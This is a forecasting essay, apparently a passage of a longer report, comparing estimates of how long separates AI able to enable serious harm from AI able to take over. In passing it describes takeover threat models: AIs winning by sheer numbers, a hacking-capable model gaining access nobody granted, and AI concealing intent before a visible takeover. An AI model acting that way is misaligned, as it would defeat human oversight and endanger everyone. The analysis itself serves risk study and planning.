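Ege Erdil argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that full automation of remote work, a milestone similar to TED-AI, was probably about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. He was forecasting a late arrival more than a slow takeoff, but if the interval began in 2025 or 2026, a late arrival lengthens it just as much.

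His main argument is based on revenue. He estimated that people who could work remotely earn roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide. At a constant growth rate, the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years, but he expected growth to slow well before then, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about a tenth as fast after the dotcom crash.

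AI companies have not slowed down in that way so far. In December 2025, AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach Erdil's $20 trillion around the end of 2030, sooner than in even his extrapolation without a slowdown. But revenue would have to grow a thousandfold to get there, and the slowdown he expects could come at any point before then.

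Erdil also doubts that AI can speed up its own development much without more chips. He argues that many software advances work only at large scale, so AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon stop making progress. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months in the next decade while the world's stock of chips no more than doubled. He did not expect substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's November estimate for Anthropic counts against this, though a doubling in pace is far less than a tenfold increase.

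Erdil expects that replacing all remote workers will at first take at least as much computation as their brains perform. He estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could match only about 4 million brains. This shortage is a serious problem for Karnofsky's argument, in which human-level AIs win because there are hundreds of millions of them, but less of a problem for takeover by a smaller group of AIs that outclass every human expert.

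*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also predicts that change will take decades, mainly because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. As with Davidson's model, slow adoption by itself does little to delay the takeover threshold. The essay's stronger argument is that an AI's power depends on what people let it control, not just on its ability. If institutions keep AI away from weapons, money and infrastructure, it needs much more skill to defeat them. This argument's main weakness is that AI companies give their own models important work long before hospitals or power companies do, and a model that is good at hacking can gain access that nobody granted it.

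Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues for a gradual transition. He expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This is slow only in relative terms, since doubling output in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. His strongest argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. If some AI could transform the world, an AI nearly as good should exist a little earlier and would already be valuable enough for companies to use widely.

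If Christiano is right, people should see several years of extraordinary economic growth before the most dangerous period. But Kokotajlo complains in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's, so AI could become far better at research while economic growth barely changed. Christiano gives good reason to expect intermediate AI systems to exist, but less reason to expect them to be widely used for years before stronger ones replace them.

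### Group forecasts

In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), users of the forecasting website Metaculus forecast the length of takeoff, measured from weak artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the first superintelligent AI. Weak AGI has to meet a lower bar than the site sets for full general AI. In October 2026 the median was 28 months, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from about 8 months to almost 10 years. The median had been 33 months a year earlier and 42 months in November 2024.

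The interval also includes the time from the harm threshold to weak AGI. The site's median date for weak AGI is September 2027, and adding 28 months gives January 2030 for superintelligence. Yet the site's median for full general AI, presumably an easier milestone, is November 2030. The two forecasts need not conflict, because different people answered and medians cannot simply be added, but January 2030 is probably too early to be the true median for superintelligence.

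Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, declined to answer the Metaculus question because he didn't want to take the time to understand exactly how it defined its terms and worried that the result might depend on finicky details. But he said the AI Futures Model was close to his views on the time from weak AGI to ASI, for various definitions of each.

Metaculus's numbers support his caution. A related question is about a superintelligent "oracle", a term that usually means an AI that answers questions instead of acting in the world. In November 2024, the median was 42 months for casens's question and 20 months for the oracle question.

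A February 2026 survey covered 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. They gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036. One respondent would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. These dates are probably earlier than those of AI experts in general, because people who expect AGI in the distant future are less likely to become AI safety leaders.

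The table measures each forecast from September 2026, when OpenAI gave Astra a Critical cyber rating. Starting instead in May 2025, the earliest candidate date for the harm threshold, would add 16 months to every row.

| Forecast | End point | Date, stated or implied | Years after September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | Around the start of 2028 | 1.3 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Superintelligence | January 2030 | 3.3 |
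| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | Superintelligence | Late 2032 to early 2034 | 6 to 7 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI that could do over 90% of jobs | 2033 | 6 to 7 |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Parity in building AI and winning wars | Late 2034 | 8 |
| Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 | 18 to 19 |

Only the forecast in the first row reflects METR's November evidence, and some of the other forecasters would probably give earlier dates now. Greenblatt and the AI safety leaders also chose demanding end points that include physical work. But different definitions can't explain the whole spread, because the forecasts for TED-AI and full automation of remote work are about 17 years apart even though the milestones are similar.

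### What deliberate slowing would change

For its dates, the AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It adopted this assumption in August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Until then, its documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Greenblatt's forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action but include ordinary regulatory delays. Metaculus users can allow for any slowdown they think likely. Some of the disagreement in the table may therefore come from different assumptions about political delays.

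A strong enough policy could matter more than any parameter in the models. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan rather than predicting it, and gives something like it only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. A ten-year delay with that probability makes the average forecast date six months to two years later, but changes the median much less.

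How Plan A affects the interval also depends on how capable AI must be to disempower humanity. The plan pauses AI development at the TED-AI level in the mid-2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. If TED-AI is capable enough to disempower humanity, AI reaches that point before the pause begins. The slower approach to TED-AI would still lengthen the interval, but the pause itself would not. The pause would have to help by giving safety research more time and by spreading AI among many companies and countries.

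Other proposals involve much shorter delays. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Five such waits in a row would add 10 to 15 months. That is far less than Plan A's ten years, but it could nearly double the 16-month interval in the first row of the table.

Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough to make superintelligence safe. He expects that researchers would have to stop several times, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. He is not sure that even ten years would be enough, though he thinks trustworthy AIs doing the research at 100 times human speed might solve the problem within a few years.

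A pause that collapsed could leave less time than its supporters hoped. The world would keep building chips during the pause, so companies might resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, and the remaining steps to superintelligence would go faster. To prevent this, Plan A calls for destroying data centres built since the agreement if the deal breaks down.

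## How far the estimate moves with the definitions

The interval could be anywhere from a little over a year to about half a century, depending on the definitions and forecasts used. The table shows the number of years from four possible dates for the harm threshold to four for the takeover threshold.

| Start of the interval | TED-AI, start of 2028 | ASI, start of 2030 | Self-sufficient AI, Cotra, early 2036 | Self-sufficient AI, Lee, about 2076 |
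|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025: a developer cannot rule out serious help with biological weapons | 2.7 | 4.7 | 10.7 | 51 |
| April 2026: Mythos Preview's leap in hacking ability | 1.8 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 50 |
| September 2026: an open-weight model comes close to that ability | 1.3 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 50 |
| Not yet shown in December 2026: a novice with AI completes a biological weapon | Under 1.1, perhaps negative | Under 3.1, perhaps negative | Under 9.1 | Under 50 |

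The interval is 1.8 years if it runs from April 2026 to January 2028, 4.7 years if it runs from May 2025 to January 2030, and about 50 years if it runs from April 2026 to Lee's median.

The dates are less precise than their decimals imply. The TED-AI column uses the midpoint of the 35% to 65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give for TED-AI before 2028. The superintelligence column uses January 2030, the date implied by the Metaculus forecasts. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) also expects superintelligence by 2030. The two-year gap between the columns comes from using different forecasters, and nobody cited here predicts that the step from TED-AI to superintelligence will take two years.

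Cotra's date is an upper limit on her median. In January 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI might become self-sufficient within five years and would more likely than not do so within ten, so her median could fall well before 2036. Her median for a milestone close to parity in AI production is mid-2032, and parity should not come before bare self-sufficiency. Using mid-2032 would shorten the interval, which starts in April 2026, from 9.8 years to about 6.

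April 2026 is also slightly late for the hacking leap, because that is when Anthropic announced the model. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, date the ability to March at the latest, and AI Futures Project dates Anthropic's first internal use of the model to 24 February. Counting from 24 February would add about six weeks to each figure in that row.

### Which choice matters most

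Moving the start from May 2025 to September 2026 shortens the interval by 16 months, whatever the end point. Redefining the end point changes the interval by much more.

| What changes | What stays the same | Effect on the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold, from May 2025 to September 2026 | Takeover threshold and its date | 1.3 years |
| Takeover threshold, from TED-AI to self-sufficient AI by early 2036 | Harm threshold | 8 years |
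| Forecast, from the TED-AI column's to Erdil's | Roughly the same takeover threshold | 12 years |
| Forecast, from Cotra's to Lee's | Self-sufficient AI as the takeover threshold | 40 years |

The third row uses a newer figure for Erdil, whose median for full automation is now 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). If Erdil counts physical work as part of full automation, the comparison with TED-AI exaggerates the disagreement.

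Disagreement about speed therefore has the largest effect, followed by the definition of the takeover threshold. Individual forecasters are also very uncertain about speed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will go from the human range to superhuman in less than a year, a 50% chance that it will take less than four years, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten. The middle half of his forecast spans nine years, even though both milestones are fixed. In December 2025, AI Futures Project gave Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of the Automated Coder as mid-2027 and 2085.

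New evidence can move a forecast as much as any choice among the dated harm thresholds. In April 2026, according to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in mid-2028. By November, he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build, in 2027.

The choice of takeover threshold determines which disagreements about speed matter. Cotra and Lee are 40 years apart on self-sufficient AI largely because they disagree about robots, repairs and factories. But in their debate, Cotra recalls Lee saying that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary *cognitive* abilities within ten years. That isn't a median estimate, but it suggests that most of the 40-year gap would disappear if takeover required only cognitive skill. Someone who finds Lee persuasive about hardware could still expect an interval of about ten years.

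The choice of harm threshold makes a larger proportional difference to the estimate for people who expect fast progress. With TED-AI as the end point, moving the start from September 2026 to May 2025 doubles the interval, from 16 months to 32. On Lee's forecast, the same change adds less than 3%.

Some forecasts also use an end point other than a capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes six possible end points: AI with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, AI taking over AI research, a visible takeover, and the death of everyone. The takeover threshold is of the first kind. Measuring to a visible takeover gives a longer interval if AI waits before acting, as it does for about three years in *AI 2027*. But people would lose the ability to change the outcome before the takeover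 became visible. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could lose that ability during 2027, though he considers it unlikely.

### When the harm threshold is already past

The first three rows of the main table start from events that have already happened, so only the takeover threshold is left to forecast. Whether Claude Opus 4 really crossed the harm threshold therefore doesn't change how long people have left to prepare. In December 2026, the start of 2028 is 13 months away, whether the interval starts 19 months earlier, in May 2025, or 8 months earlier, in April 2026.

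The choice of start date affects how to interpret the lack of a catastrophe so far. If the hazard of a catastrophe from misuse had been 1% a month since May 2025, the chance of getting through 19 months without one would be 83%. At 5% a month, it would be 39%. The lack of a catastrophe is therefore some evidence against a hazard as high as 5%, but almost none against 1%. Counting from April 2026 weakens this evidence, since even at 5% a month the chance of getting through eight months is 67%.

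In an interview published in November 2026, Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for a gradual takeoff, gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This implies a one in three chance that the interval is at most 19 months if it began in April 2026, or 30 months if it began in May 2025. The capability he describes is closer to the takeover threshold than those in most forecasts, but overthrowing one government is easier than disempowering humanity, so the chance of reaching the full threshold in that time should be somewhat lower.

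### Harm thresholds that come late

A very demanding harm threshold can shrink the interval to nothing or make it negative. Suppose the threshold is a novice completing a biological weapon with AI's help, and this first happens in July 2028. If TED-AI arrives in January 2028 and is able to take over, the interval is minus six months. Trained people or organised groups could still have got dangerous help from AI long before the threshold was met.

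The order might appear reversed only because the evidence came late. If AI could coach a novice through the work in early 2027 but a trial did not confirm it until 2028, the ability would still have come first. A reversal could also be real, because a novice needs materials and manual skill as well as advice. By definition, TED-AI would be at least as good as top experts at almost all the cognitive parts of the job, including teaching. If novices still failed with its help, the cause would probably be physical obstacles or police intervention. A definition that requires novices to succeed despite these obstacles might never be met, and then there would be no interval to measure.

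Thresholds for new biological weapons are more likely to give a very short interval than a negative one. AI that could do the work of the specialised experts needed to develop such a weapon would already meet much of the definition of TED-AI in one field. If TED-AI arrives at the start of 2028, the interval from this threshold is at most 13 months and could be close to zero.

### Counting only widely held abilities

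Measuring from public access shortens the interval by the open-weight lag. In the main table, this lag is five months, from April to September 2026, which is about a quarter of the interval to TED-AI but only 1% of the interval based on Lee's forecast. In a comparison cited by AI Futures Project, Chinese models were about seven months behind the leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so five months may slightly understate the lag in general ability.

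The same adjustment doesn't apply to the disempowerment threshold, since a takeover from inside a company needs no public release. If a forecaster measured both thresholds by public access and the lags before release were equal, the interval would not change.

### Why medians do not subtract

Subtracting the start date from the end date is safe in the first three rows of the main table, where the start date is known, but in the fourth row both dates are unknown. The two dates are probably correlated, since faster progress in AI would bring both forward, but some causes affect only one. For example, better laboratory robots might help novices without making AI much better at strategy.

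Suppose there are three equally likely futures, in which AI reaches the harm threshold in 2027, 2029 or 2033. The takeover threshold is equally likely to come in 2028, 2032 or 2040. The median dates are 2029 and 2032, so subtracting them gives three years. The median interval, however, depends on which takeover date goes with which harm date:

| | Harm in 2027 | Harm in 2029 | Harm in 2033 | Median interval |
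|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates move together | Takeover 2028 (1 year) | Takeover 2032 (3 years) | Takeover 2040 (7 years) | 3 years |
| Dates mostly move together | Takeover 2032 (5 years) | Takeover 2028 (−1 year) | Takeover 2040 (7 years) | 5 years |
| Dates barely move together | Takeover 2028 (1 year) | Takeover 2040 (11 years) | Takeover 2032 (−1 year) | 1 year |

Subtracting one median from the other gives the right answer only in the first of the three cases, although the medians are the same in all three. Subtracting the average dates gives the correct average interval, 3.7 years, in every case. But averages don't help with a forecast like Lee's, which allows for AI never becoming self-sufficient.

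Comparing medians can also mislead about which event comes first. Astral Codex Ten argues that because Alexander's median time to superhuman AI is shorter than his median time for human-range AI to spread, superhuman AI comes first in most of the futures he predicts. That may well be true, but it does not follow from the medians. If superhuman AI took 1, 4 and 9 years to arrive in three equally likely futures, and human-range AI took 10, 3 and 5 years to spread in those same futures, superhuman AI would have the shorter median (4 years against 5) but would come first only in the first future.

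The safer method is to calculate the interval separately in each simulated future, then take the median. Halstead does something similar for the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. He thought the model was too confident that the Automated Coder would come soon, so he cut the probability of its arrival from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. According to AI Futures Project, he did this by reweighting the simulated runs. Each run kept its own takeoff length, apart from his limits on very long and very short ones, which preserved the link between an early start and a fast takeoff. No published model does this for the whole interval, because none simulates the harm threshold.

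### How much wording alone can do

Cotra warns that a new definition can "double or triple" a median forecast, and the main table is consistent with this. Counting from December 2026, TED-AI is 13 months away and superintelligence is 37, nearly three times as long. Self-sufficient AI, which is forecast to arrive by early 2036, is about eight times as far away as TED-AI. Forecasters can also use the same phrase for different thresholds. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, counts AI research as fully automated if a company that fired its technical staff would slow down by less than 25%, while Greenblatt sets the limit at about 5%.

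Those definitions describe different events, so the dates should differ. It is harder to explain the gap in the 2023 survey of AI researchers between 2047 for every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some of their 2,778 respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption by companies.

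The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and the researchers who ran them do not know why. Before answering the occupations question, people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. The most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs. Thinking through examples may have made full automation seem harder. Only the tasks question told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment, which its wording rules out.

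The format of the question also had a large effect. Researchers who were asked for the year by which the tasks milestone had a 50% chance of being reached put it 17 years away. Those who were asked for the probability of reaching it within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50, gave answers that put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, and weighted the two equally.

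The survey is therefore evidence partly that definitions affect the estimates and partly that many respondents had no settled date in mind. A precise definition of the takeover threshold would help with the first problem but not the second. The wording affected early dates less than medians. The forecast reached a 10% chance in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations, a gap of 10 years, compared with 69 years between the medians.

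### Whether so sensitive a number is useful

The longest interval in the table is about 40 times as long as the shortest. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that these estimates give no guidance, because a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing the thresholds. That criticism is fair when a forecaster says "the gap is five years" without defining the thresholds.

When an estimate states both thresholds, as in "twenty-one months from Mythos Preview to TED-AI", people can check, dispute and update it. They can also see which evidence is relevant. A hospital planning for pandemics can ignore most of the argument about humanoid robots, while someone worried about human extinction needs to follow it closely. But precise thresholds cannot settle disagreements about speed, since Cotra and Lee mean the same thing by self-sufficient AI and still differ by 40 years.

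Forecasters whose medians are far apart can also disagree less about the next few years. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more capable than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Patel reports that they do not consider this a huge difference, and that both think society needs a plan for that possibility. For a decision about 2027 or 2028, the chance that the interval ends by then is more useful than its median length.

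Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts in this way, to choose scenarios to prepare for instead of a single date to plan around. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. The RAND reviewers also want governments to name events that would make them reconsider. One example the reviewers give is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, which would call for revising the assumptions behind long timelines. If the software work Greenblatt watched AI agents do counts, this has already happened, and plans that rely on the right-hand side of the table need review.
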